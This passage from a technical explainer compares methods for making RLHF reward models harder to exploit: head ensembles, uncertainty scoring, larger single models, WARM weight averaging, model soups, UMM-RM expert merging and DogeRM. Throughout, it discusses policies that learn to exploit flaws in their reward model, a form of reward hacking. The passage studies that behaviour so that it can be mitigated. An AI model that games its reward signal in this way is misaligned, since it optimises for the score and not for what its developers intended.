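2. They train several two-output heads on the shared trunk with a squared-error loss and assign each training example to a head at random. During this stage, the score is a random draw from the head's normal distribution, so a head that is unsure produces noisier scores.

The random assignment gives each head different data without adding computation, which counteracts the heads' tendency to converge. However, all the examples shape the shared trunk. The squared-error loss also keeps the heads' scores on a common scale.

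During policy training, every head scores the response, and the main reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. The method adds this reward, weighted by λ, to a worst-case term weighted by 1 − λ. Yan and colleagues include both because optimizing only the worst case tends to produce mediocre policies.

Choosing the most confident head is risky. Suppose four of five heads give a poor response 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the fifth gives it 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The fifth head's score becomes the main reward, so with λ = 0.4 the combined reward is 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9, compared with 1.2 for a simple mean of the five. The method works only if heads that overrate a response also give it a higher standard deviation. Yan and colleagues report that the standard deviation does reflect a head's confidence, but a head can be confidently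 wrong about responses that a policy has learned to exploit.

Their worst-case term is also milder than the minimum that Coste and colleagues used. It takes the reward function under which the policy does worst overall, instead of the lowest score for each response. If one head scores two responses 1 and 3 and another scores them 3 and 1, the lowest score for each response is 1, so the average of the minimums is 1. Each head's average is 2, so the worst case over heads is 2. In general, the average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages. AdvPO takes its worst case over a range of possible heads in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response.

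Yan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy problem that has eight prompts, eight responses and one right answer per prompt. Even with perfectly accurate labels, a reward model trained on two comparisons per prompt led to a flawed policy. Adding three more reward models with different seeds and setting λ = 0.4 led to the right answers. These reward models were separate, so the result supports the worst-case term but is little evidence about heads that share a trunk. For large language models, the paper reports that the method outperformed standard RLHF on several benchmarks and was more stable in long training runs.

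### Whether cheap disagreement still tracks error

A cheap ensemble can reach good accuracy and still be useless for caution if its members disagree equally about right and wrong predictions. *RewardUQ* measures this directly. Each reward gets an interval, the members' mean plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The simplest version of its score is

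(share of correct predictions that are confident) − (share of wrong predictions that are confident)

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 comparisons right. It is confident about 350 of those 700 and about 60 of the 300 it gets wrong, so its score is 350/700 − 60/300 = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. A score of zero would mean that confidence carries no information about correctness. The framework's main ranking uses a version that also gives some weight to accuracy.

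The comparison covers head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and Bayesian output layers. The team concluded that the size of the reward model and the model it starts from mattered most, and that most earlier studies would have done better with different choices. In particular, most started from general-purpose language models, but a network already tuned for reward modeling would have worked better. This agrees with the finding that adapters need a base that can already score responses. Published differences between ensemble designs may therefore come partly from different starting models.

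Later comparisons have also found no low-compute method that is consistently good. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested how accurately reward models predict on the half of the samples they are most confident about. It included full ensembles and packed ensembles, which divide one network into several smaller subnetworks that run in a single pass. Existing methods improved on random selection to varying degrees, and their performance was inconsistent across three datasets and several metrics. The paper's own method did best, but proposed methods usually do in the papers that introduce them.

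Full ensembles are not a reliable standard for judging designs that share weights. In tests by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, both an ensemble of five full 8-billion-parameter reward models and BRME assigned about the same average uncertainty to ordinary chat as to unfamiliar mathematics, legal questions and foreign-language text. The full ensemble's members share no weights after finetuning, so weight sharing can't have caused its failure. Their common base model and training data are more likely causes.

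### One larger reward model or several smaller ones

A developer with enough memory and scoring time for five reward models could instead use one model five times as large. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging five members leaves 60% of a single member's error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 84% if the correlation is 0.8. The larger model is the better choice if its error variance is lower than the ensemble's. It may also make fewer of the mistakes that all the small models share, which the formula doesn't account for.

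Eisenstein and colleagues used five-member ensembles and three model sizes about four times apart, so their experiments allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and the next larger single model. The table rearranges their best-of-n win rates. In each row the ensemble has more total parameters than the single model, 43% more when its members have 220 million parameters and 28% more in the other rows.

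| Task | Members compared with a single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | Single larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | five 220M, one 770M | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Reddit summaries | five 770M, one 3B | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | five 220M, one 770M | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue | five 770M, one 3B | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

The single larger model does better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the dialogue comparison with the pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models, which required five pretraining runs.

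Under reinforcement learning, the result depends more on model size. On Reddit summaries with the weakest KL penalty, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did better than one 3-billion-parameter model if the five were pretrained separately, but worse if they shared a pretrained base. With 220-million-parameter members, both kinds of ensemble did far worse than a single 770-million-parameter model.

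The dialogue results show the same weakness in small members. When the KL coefficient fell from 0.05 to 0.025, the score of the policy trained against five finetuned 220-million-parameter models fell from 1.50 to 0.04. With 770-million-parameter members it rose from 2.09 to 2.20, and with 3-billion-parameter members from 2.15 to 2.48. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the 220-million-parameter ensemble's score at the lower coefficient only to 0.24. Neither adding members nor combining their scores more conservatively made up for reward models that were too small. The judge that produced these scores may make some of the same errors as the reward models.

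Zhang and colleagues compared the uncertainty formula on one 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together have 29% more parameters. A 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, 30% of which were reversed at random. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty and checked whether each measure of uncertainty rose with the gap between learned reward and gold reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty rose with the gap on both dialogue and summaries. The small ensemble's disagreement tracked the gap less well, and on summaries it did not rise steadily. Increasing the ensemble to five members did not fix this. They suggest that 3-billion-parameter models can't represent the preferences well enough.

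They also trained policies on human preferences. On 200 dialogue prompts, the policy that used the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a penalty based on the formula won 39.5% of comparisons against the penalized three-model ensemble and lost 31%. On 100 summary prompts, it won 64% and lost 26%. The formula wasn't the only reason for these results, because a single larger model with no uncertainty estimate did about as well as the penalized ensemble of smaller ones. AdvPO's margin (wins minus losses) over ordinary PPO with one 7-billion-parameter model and no uncertainty estimate was 11 points on dialogue and 57 on summaries, and its margin over the three-model ensemble was 12.5 and 57. This comparison is indirect, and each margin has a sampling error of about 5 to 8 points. The small models also came from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Llama, so the models differed in more than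 size.

For a developer choosing among existing pretrained models, this evidence favors one larger reward model over several small ones from the same base. Heads or the last-layer formula can then estimate its uncertainty with almost no extra compute. The case for an ensemble is stronger when its members were pretrained separately and each is already large enough to score responses reasonably well. But the largest reward model in these budget comparisons had 7 billion parameters, and models above that size may gain less from being made larger.

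A developer who has already finetuned five reward models can ensemble them without further training. Averaging their weights into one model removes the extra memory and scoring time, but it also removes the disagreement between members that a cautious rule needs.

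## Averaging the weights of several reward models

The best-known method for merging reward models is WARM (weight averaged reward models). Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind finetuned several reward models from one starting point and averaged them, parameter by parameter, into a single model. They adapted the idea from "model soups", which average finetuned image classifiers. During policy training, the merged model needs no more memory or scoring time than one ordinary reward model.

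### How the method builds one model

The developer begins with a language model that has already learned the task from example answers, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Freeze the language model and train only a small output layer that turns its final state into a score. This is called linear probing.
2. Make M copies of the network with this output layer. Finetune each copy in full on the same comparisons, with small variations between the runs.
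3. Average the resulting parameter lists φ₁ to φ_M:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The training runs have to differ enough to make different mistakes, but not so much that averaging their weights stops working. Ramé and colleagues trained each run on the comparisons in a different order, with a learning rate drawn from three values between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and a dropout rate of either 5% or 10%.

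Linear probing, which trains the output layer before the rest of the network, affects whether the average works. A randomly initialized output layer sends large, arbitrary corrections back into the network during the first steps, which can distort what the network learned in pretraining and push the runs apart. Starting every run from the same trained output layer keeps them closer together. In slides about the project, Ramé writes that weight averaging consistently matched or beat score averaging, except when linear probing was skipped.

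The team also varied the reward models by starting their training runs from different checkpoints of the supervised training that precedes reward modeling. It named this method Baklava, after the diamond shape of its diagram. The supervised training lasted 12,000 steps, and the team used the checkpoints at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. These checkpoints require no extra training, since the supervised run is needed anyway. But starting from a checkpoint too early in that run would drastically reduce the reward model's accuracy.

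Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward model's training, which requires only one finetuning run, but this did not work as well. The early checkpoints were less accurate, and the late ones were too similar to each other for averaging them to help much. WARM therefore still needs M finetuning runs, although they can run in parallel on separate machines without communicating.

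### Why averaging two networks usually fails

Averaging the weights of two good networks does not necessarily produce a good network. Suppose a reward model has two hidden units. The first computes a response's accuracy a and has an output weight of +1, and the second computes its excess length l and has an output weight of −1, so the score is a − l. A second model computes the same score with the two units in the opposite order. In the average of the two models, each hidden unit computes (a + l)/2 and has an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so every response scores zero.

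Both models were right, but they stored the same knowledge in different places. Networks trained separately from random starting weights are likely to end up like this, because training doesn't determine which unit does which job.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when averaging works. They built 30 mixtures of two trained networks W₁ and W₂, each of the form α·W₁ + (1 − α)·W₂ with α between 0 and 1, and measured each mixture's error. The error barrier is the highest error on the line between W₁ and W₂ minus the mean error of W₁ and W₂. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero, and the researchers accepted barriers below 2%. *Model Merging* (2026) uses the same test with the loss instead of the error rate.

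The researchers made two copies of an image classifier and trained them on the same data in different orders. When the copies started from the same random weights, every network except the smallest had a large barrier between its copies, and mixtures near the midpoint did no better than random guessing. They then trained one network for a while before copying it. For a small network on the CIFAR-10 images, sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier. For ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset, it took about 20%.

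Copies made later also have less training time left to drift apart, which could have explained the result. The team checked this on the CIFAR-10 networks by training the copies for a full-length run after copying. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the shared training before copying accounts for the result.

Pretraining gives reward models a very long shared beginning. The earlier comparison of image classifiers in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* points the same way, since classifiers that started from the same pretrained weights ended up in one low-loss region. Ramé and colleagues state the property they need in terms of accuracy. If Acc is the share of comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly, then for every λ between 0 and 1,

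Acc((1 − λ)·φ₁ + λ·φ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

If two models are right on 76.0% and 76.2% of comparisons, averaging their weights equally should give a model that is right on at least 76.1%. The researchers observed this in pairs of their own reward models, but it isn't guaranteed for every pair of models with the same base. They acknowledge that other work has found limits to it, including the study of language models that fell into a few different basins after finetuning.

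This requirement limits how much the merged models can differ. It rules out the separately pretrained ensemble members that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their largest gains.

### Averaging nearby weights is close to averaging scores

If the models' weights are all close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same scores as running every model and averaging the results. Ramé and colleagues justify this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope and curvature there.

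Write each model's parameters as φᵢ = φ̄ + δᵢ, where φ̄ is the average and δᵢ is model i's deviation from it. For one response, let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters at φ̄, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives. Then

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g·δᵢ + ½·δᵢᵀHδᵢ

Now average over the models. The deviations sum to zero by definition, so the term with g disappears:

mean score ≈ r(φ̄) + ½ · average of δᵢᵀHδᵢ

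The score of the weight-averaged model, r(φ̄), therefore differs from the mean of the individual models' scores only by a term that grows with the square of the deviations of their weights from φ̄. Halving the distance between the models cuts this difference to a quarter.

An example is a model that scores a response as u·v, where u is its one hidden weight and v is its one output weight. If one run ends at u = v = 1.1 and the other at u = v = 0.9, their scores are 1.21 and 0.81, with a mean of 1.01. Averaging the weights gives u = v = 1 and a score of 1.00, which is 0.01 lower. If the runs end at 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the mean score is 1.25 and the averaged model still scores 1.00, a gap of 0.25. The weights are five times as far from their average, and the gap is 25 times as large.

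As long as the approximation holds, the earlier results about score averaging carry over, including the limit that shared errors set.

### Features that only some runs learn

Weight averaging did slightly better than score averaging on unfamiliar data in the team's experiments and in earlier work on images. The Taylor argument implies only that the two should perform similarly. Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model, adapted from work by Yong Lin and colleagues, in which each run either learns a feature or doesn't.

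Each input belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and consists of several features. Feature j has a fixed direction z_j, and its part of the input is approximately y·z_j, so every feature predicts the class. A run has two layers. The lower layer selects features, with f_j = 1 if the run learned to use feature j and f_j = 0 if it didn't. The output layer ω puts a weight of z_j on each selected feature and nothing on the others. Let p_j be the probability that a run learns feature j. With every z_j scaled to length 1, the score of a single run is roughly

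r = y · Σ f_j

Averaging the scores of many runs averages f_j over the runs, so feature j counts with weight p_j. Averaging the weights instead averages each layer separately. The averaged lower layer passes on a fraction p_j of the feature, and the averaged output layer multiplies it by p_j again, so feature j ends up with weight p_j².

Suppose nine in ten training runs learn that a good summary covers the main point of the post, and two in ten learn a quirk of the training data. Averaging the models' scores gives these features coefficients of 0.9 and 0.2, while averaging their weights gives 0.81 and 0.04. The useful feature therefore counts 4.5 times as much as the quirk under score averaging and about 20 times as much under weight averaging.

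These values apply to an unlimited number of runs. With M runs, the expected weight under weight averaging is p² + p(1 − p)/M:

| Share of runs that learn the feature | Averaging scores | Averaging weights of 2 runs | Averaging weights of 6 runs | Averaging weights, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
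| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The first row applies to any false cue that every run learns. If the labelers slightly favored long summaries and all the runs picked this up, p and p² are both 1, and the averaged model rewards length in full. Compared with a useful feature that half the runs learn, the cue counts twice as much under score averaging and four times as much under weight averaging. By this argument, averaging weights should suppress mistakes peculiar to individual runs and slightly increase the relative influence of mistakes that all the runs share.

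The gap between p and p² is the curvature term that the Taylor argument neglects. In the two-weight example, if half the runs learn a feature, those runs are at u = v = 1 and the rest are at u = v = 0. The mean of their scores is 0.5, but the averaged model scores 0.25. The more closely similar the runs are on a given feature, the less the assumption that they learn different features holds for it.

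The feature model relies on several simplifications:

- The features point in perpendicular directions, and each arrives with very little noise.
- A run uses a feature completely or not at all.
- Each run has unlimited training data, and its output layer is the best linear fit for the features that the run selected.
- The network has only two layers.
- The number of runs goes to infinity.

The theoretical model also leaves out the memorization of wrong labels, which Ramé and colleagues want to explain, because every label in it is correct. They infer that runs use features with a low p to fit wrong labels, which is plausible but does not follow from the derivation. The "all or nothing" assumption also fits finetuned models poorly, because runs with the same pretrained base begin with the same features and adjust how strongly they use each one.

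Real reward models have dozens of layers. Ramé and colleagues note that if the same assumptions held at each of L layers, the weight would be p^L. For a 32-layer network, a feature that 90% of runs learn would then keep only 3% of its strength, and averaging would remove most of what the runs learned. But their weight-averaged models were as accurate as the score-averaged ones or slightly better, so the formula can't be taken literally for deep networks. The conference version of the paper leaves an analysis under weaker assumptions to future work. For now, p² is best treated as explaining the direction of the effect but not its size.

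They also suggest that the averaged reward changes less abruptly when a response changes slightly, because it relies less on features specific to one training run. A smoother reward should make reinforcement learning more stable. They support this with results from other areas of reinforcement learning but did not measure the smoothness of their reward models.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar summaries

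The experiments used the Reddit summarization task of Stiennon and colleagues, with 123,000 posts and summaries written by GPT-3 variants. PaLM-L, a large language model, provided the preference labels in place of people. It reasoned step by step before choosing, and the team ran it on each pair of summaries in both orders to cancel any preference for position. The reward models came from the smallest version of PaLM. According to the slides, they had 1 billion parameters, the policy had 8 billion and the labeling model had 340 billion.

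To test the reward models on unfamiliar text, the team built 92,000 comparisons between summaries sampled at high temperature from several policies. Some policies had only been pretrained, and others had also gone through supervised training or reinforcement learning. The comparisons are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the text a reward model scores as a policy changes.

The team merged two models at a time, in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other. The pairs came from two checkpoints of one run, two runs with the same settings, two runs with different learning rates, and two runs with different Baklava starting points. All accuracies were between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Merging raised accuracy over the individual models by less than one percentage point, and weight averaging and score averaging gave nearly the same accuracy. The gain was smallest for the two checkpoints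 from one run.

The team also trained ten reward models and averaged between one and ten of them in different orders. Adding them from most to least accurate worked reliably, and accuracy stayed between roughly 75% and 77% whatever the order. The "two-model" and "six-model" averages in the later experiments are therefore the best two and best six of the ten, ranked by accuracy on the unfamiliar set. The team used the same data to choose the models and to report their accuracy, which would slightly inflate the results. Copying this procedure would require labeled comparisons of text from optimized policies.

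### Training on reversed labels

Ramé and colleagues then reversed a random 25% of the training labels, as Coste and colleagues had done, and compared the two kinds of averaging on four sets of comparisons:

- On the training comparisons with reversed labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced clearly fewer of the wrong labels.
- On the training comparisons with correct labels, it was slightly less accurate than the score-averaged model.
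- On held-out comparisons of the same kind, it was as good or slightly better.
- On the unfamiliar summaries, it was better.

The pattern was consistent across many pairs of runs and fits the idea that weight averaging memorizes less. The differences were largest on the reversed labels, at around six percentage points, and were mostly within one or two points on the other sets.

Much of the memorization remained after averaging, however. For the pair of runs in the main text, the models reproduced about 45% to 49% of the reversed labels, with the weight-averaged model lowest. A model that had ignored the wrong labels and ranked training pairs as well as held-out ones (about 77% correctly) would have reproduced only about 23%. Training on the reversed labels had cut accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries by about five points, from roughly 76% to 71%, and averaging the weights of two models recovered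 less than one point.

Random reversals are also the easiest label errors for this method to handle, as they are for ensembles. Each run fits a somewhat different part of the noise, so the resulting features have a low p.

### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, the team sampled from two policies that had only supervised training. They drew up to 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts from a PaLM model and up to 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts from a T5 model. These maximums correspond to KL distances of 1.2 and 5.9 nats. The team scored the chosen summaries with a "control" reward model that was not used to select them. It was larger than the reward models under test, had a separate pretraining run, and reached 80.1% accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries.

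The weight average of six reward models chose summaries with the highest control scores, followed by the weight average of two. Both beat averaging the scores of two models and using either of the two best single models, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were reversed. Single models were also hard to rank in advance. With T5 and clean labels, the second most accurate model on the unfamiliar set chose better summaries than the most accurate one.

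PaLM-L also judged the T5 summaries in pairs. Summaries that the merged models selected won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a randomly picked summary. Every other method lost more often than it won against the six-model average, with win rates as low as roughly 38% with clean labels and 30% with reversed labels. Quality kept improving up to n = 1,000 with the six-model average, so this test was too mild to produce overoptimization.

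### Reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the policy was trained with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and a KL coefficient of 0.003 for clean labels and 0.01 for reversed ones. The control score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the control score and delayed the collapse. Policies trained on the mean score of two models still collapsed early and did worse than policies trained on a single model made by averaging the two models' weights.

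PaLM-L compared the resulting policies. The best one, trained for 3,500 steps against the six-model average, won 99.8% of comparisons with the initial policy. A policy trained with a single reward model won 98.5%, according to the slides. Both rates are close to 100%, so a direct comparison is more informative. The 3,500-step policy won 79.4% of direct comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

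The researchers chose 3,500 steps because the control score was best there. A developer with no independent reward model would need another way to decide when to stop, such as human evaluations. A delayed collapse helps because it widens the range of stopping points that give a good policy. Policies trained with merged reward models beat the single-model policy over a large range of training steps, even when the team averaged only two models.

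Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four additional models, which were the least accurate of the ten, kept the peak from rising. Another possible reason is that ten models from one base share so many errors that adding the last four removes very little of the remaining error. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the weakest models were always added last.

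The best KL coefficient was lower with the merged model than with a single one, as Coste and colleagues had found for cautious combinations of scores. Ramé and colleagues conclude that the merged reward stays reliable at larger KL distances. Some of the effect may also come from scale. If averaging shrinks the differences between scores, as the feature model predicts, the same coefficient has more weight relative to the reward, so the best coefficient will be smaller. The team also plotted the control score against KL distance, which avoids most of this problem, and merged models scored higher there as well.

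### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The team ran score averaging with only two models, "for computational reasons". The widest gaps in the results are between six models with averaged weights and two models with averaged scores, and six models would probably do better than two under either method. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging six models is equivalent to averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging two is equivalent to averaging 1.3. Based on the sizes in the slides, six separate reward models would have had about 6 billion parameters in total, fewer than the policy. The experiments don't show whether averaging the weights of six models works better than averaging their scores.

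Weight averaging performed better than ensembling in the fair comparison, which used two models for each method. This is surprising because the two methods had nearly the same accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries. Weight averaging may remove errors that a policy would exploit but that rarely change the result of a comparison in a fixed test set. Coste and colleagues also found that loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to exploitability. The gap could also reflect differences between training runs, which can be large once a policy begins to exploit its reward model.

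Ramé and colleagues compared WARM only with the plain mean, not with cautious rules such as the minimum and the variance rule. Both of these did better than the mean in the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues.

PaLM-L made the training labels and also judged the final policies, as the gold model did in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. The 79.4% figure therefore reflects exploitation that the labeler would notice, such as incoherent text, but not exploitation of the labeler's own errors.

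Ramé and colleagues defend this design by citing earlier work in which an AI labeler of this kind agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another. They also say that human preferences would have been ideal for evaluating their models. Even with similar rates of agreement, the errors can still differ, because one model repeats its own mistakes while people's mistakes vary from person to person.

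The control reward model is a partial check on the results because it comes from a different pretraining run than the reward models it evaluates. The team also tried Gao and colleagues' design, in which the control model creates the training labels and then scores the results. The merged models again did best under best-of-n. They preferred the AI-labeler design because labels from the control model changed how much the finetuned reward models differed from one another.

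All of this concerns one task, summarizing Reddit posts. The summaries are short, and the typical ways to exploit a reward model for them, such as writing more or copying from the post, are easy to describe. In dialogue, code and mathematical reasoning, a policy can exploit a reward model in other ways. Other groups have since tried the method outside this setting.

### One score and no warning

A merged model gives each response one score, so a developer can't take a minimum over its members or subtract a penalty for their disagreement. In the earlier example, four reward models scored a poor response at about 0.5 and a fifth scored it at 4.0. If the models are close enough for the Taylor approximation, the merged model's score is near the mean of 1.2, which doesn't show that the fifth model disagreed with the other four. If the overrating came from a feature that only the fifth model learned,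 the p² argument suggests a lower score, but it would still be too high and still wouldn't show the disagreement.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that Eisenstein and colleagues often found the plain mean to work as well as rules that use disagreement. This argument is strongest for best-of-n and large reward models.

A developer who keeps the individual models after merging can still measure their disagreement by periodically scoring a small sample of the policy's responses with all of them. Scoring 1% of the responses with five extra models adds about 5% to the compute used for scoring. These checks wouldn't change the reward for any single response, but a rise in disagreement during training would suggest that the policy is moving toward responses the reward models haven't learned to judge. Ramé and colleagues did not test this kind of monitoring.

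The WARM paper describes two further limitations. Unlike score averaging, weight averaging can't combine reward models with different architectures or pretraining. It also doesn't remove every bias in the preference data. If each model relies mainly on a summary's length, the merged model will probably do the same. For such biases, the paper suggests methods that change how a reward model learns, such as retraining only its last layer or penalizing features that don't predict preferences reliably across datasets.

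The length example is the p = 1 case, and it resembles the long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues still got when they averaged scores.

### Use in released models

Google DeepMind has since used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase "based on improved versions of" three methods by teams at the company: BOND, WARM and WARP. (WARP averages the weights of policies instead of reward models.) The developers trained the reward models on human feedback data. Other rewards came from running code and from checking answers to math problems against known solutions.

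The procedure for the first generation was different. *Gemma* (2024) describes fitting a single reward function to human preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. To limit reward hacking, the developers used a high-capacity model as an automatic rater to compare the policy's responses with those of baseline models.

The main text of the Gemma 3 report doesn't give the number or size of the reward models, or explain how the developers improved on the published method. Its ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, cover the attention layers, long contexts, the size of the teacher model and the image encoder, but none compares averaged reward models with a single one. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on blind human votes, compared with 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. Google DeepMind also changed the architecture,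 the training data, the distillation from a larger model and the other rewards, so we can't estimate from this gap how much weight averaging contributed.

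## Other ways of merging reward models

WARM took its central step from work on image classifiers. Developers often finetune a network many times with different settings, keep the run with the best accuracy on validation data, and discard the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights of the runs instead. Their uniform recipe averages every run. Their greedy recipe is more selective:

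1. Sort the runs by validation accuracy and start with the best one.
2. Add the next run to the average. Keep it if validation accuracy does not fall, and drop it otherwise.
3. Continue until every run has had its turn.

The greedy soup can't do worse on the validation data than the best single run. Wortsman and colleagues tested both recipes on 72 finetuned copies of CLIP, a pretrained image and text model. They measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on five sets of unfamiliar images, such as sketches.

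| Method | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (5 runs) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble (averaged outputs) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The uniform soup scored below the best single run on ImageNet because the 72 runs included poor ones. Gains on text were smaller. With T5, the greedy soup scored 0.1 to 1.4 points above the best single run on four text classification tasks.

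### Choosing the members when they are reward models

The greedy recipe selects models by validation accuracy, which suits image classifiers because it measures what the developer wants. A reward model's validation accuracy measures how well it ranks ordinary responses, but the developer also needs it to resist exploitation by a policy trained against it. Coste and colleagues found that validation loss predicts this resistance poorly, so the greedy recipe could drop a reward model that resists exploitation and keep one that doesn't.

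The table gives some evidence of the same problem. Greedy selection scored a point higher than the uniform soup on familiar images but 0.7 points lower on unfamiliar ones, and an optimized policy's responses are unfamiliar to its reward model. Sample size also matters, because an accuracy near 75% on 500 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about two points, while merging gained less than one point in the WARM experiments. The error in the difference between two models is smaller when both score the same comparisons, but greedy selection could still depend partly on chance.

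The greedy test is still useful for catching a merge that has broken the network, because accuracy then falls sharply. Comparing text from optimized policies would be a better way to choose among working reward models.

### One target, several skills or several policies

Developers use "merging" for three operations. WARM averages reward models trained on the same preferences, and of the three, only this one is intended directly to make a reward model harder to exploit. A developer can also merge a reward model with a model that has a different skill, such as mathematics, so that the reward model can judge mathematical answers. Rewarded soups average policies that were each trained on a different reward, and do not change the reward models.

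### Splitting a reward model into experts and merging them back

WARM needs several training runs. UMM-RM, the method of Fu and Xue, creates its members inside one run. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which a layer has several versions, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. The eight-copy model from the earlier cost comparison is the middle stage of the method:

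1. Take a language model that has finished supervised training and make eight copies of each feed-forward layer to be expanded. One copy is the shared expert and the other seven are routed experts.
2. Train the expanded model on preference comparisons. The shared expert processes every token and contributes 75% of the layer's output. The router picks two, four or six of the other experts for each token and divides the remaining 25% among them.
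3. Freeze the network and fit one merging weight for each routed expert in each layer, using 1,000 comparisons from the training data.
4. Average the eight copies into one layer.

With Θ₀ as the shared expert's parameters and Θ₁ to Θ₇ as the others, the merged layer is

Θ = 0.75·Θ₀ + g₁·Θ₁ + … + g₇·Θ₇

where the fitted weights g add up to 0.25. The merged model has the size of an ordinary reward model and scores responses just as fast. The whole procedure took about two hours, half the training time of an ensemble of four.

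The fitting in step 3 probably changes little. Each weight starts at 0.25/7, or 3.6%, and the researchers adjust the numbers behind the weights for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If they used Adam, as in the rest of their training, each number could move by only about 0.02, which would raise an expert's weight to 3.7% at most. The result is close to an equal average of the routed experts. The calibration comparisons also come from the training data, so they are a poor test of which experts have overfitted that data.

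Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps on AlpacaFarm prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. They compared UMM-RM with a single reward model, a four-member ensemble under the mean, minimum and variance rules, and a WARM model averaged from three reward models. The main tests used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and a 13-billion-parameter gold model trained on the same human comparisons.

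With the single reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM it peaked higher and then declined, but stayed well above the single model's score. The versions trained with four or six active experts generally scored higher than the ensembles and WARM. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the responses of the policies. These are the results for the six-expert version:

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
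|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

Its margin over the mean is only 4.4 points, and the four-expert version lost to the mean, 11.8% to 17.1%. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with WARM. Even the best UMM-RM policy beat its starting policy by only 7 points, so these reward models had little quality to add.

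Their accuracy was also low. On TinyLlama, the six-expert version ranked 58.4% of harmlessness comparisons and 57.6% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, it raised helpfulness accuracy from 44.6% to 54.8%, so the single reward model it improved on was worse than guessing. Much of the gain may come from correcting the errors of weak reward models, so it may be smaller with stronger ones.

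Evidence is mixed on whether merging itself limits exploitation. With four active experts, the merged model reached higher gold scores sooner than the unmerged one and held them. With six, the merged model's gold score peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. The results also depended heavily on the shared expert's weight. At 10% the policy exploited the reward model, at 90% the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings, and 50% gave a better final score than the default of 75%. This weight would be hard to choose without a gold model.

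### Adding a skill to a reward model

Expert comparisons of mathematical proofs or programs are expensive, whereas language models already finetuned on mathematics or code are freely available. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged such models into a general reward model. They trained the reward model from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and averaged its transformer layers with those of a mathematics or code model built on the same base:

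θ_merged = λ·θ_domain + (1 − λ)·θ_reward

They kept the reward model's output layer, because the domain model has no layer that produces a score, and set λ to 0.35. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics and code comparisons of RewardBench, and the share of grade-school math problems solved with best-of-16.

| Reward model | Math | Code | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 78.9% | 35.3% |
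| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 40.7% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 40.5% |
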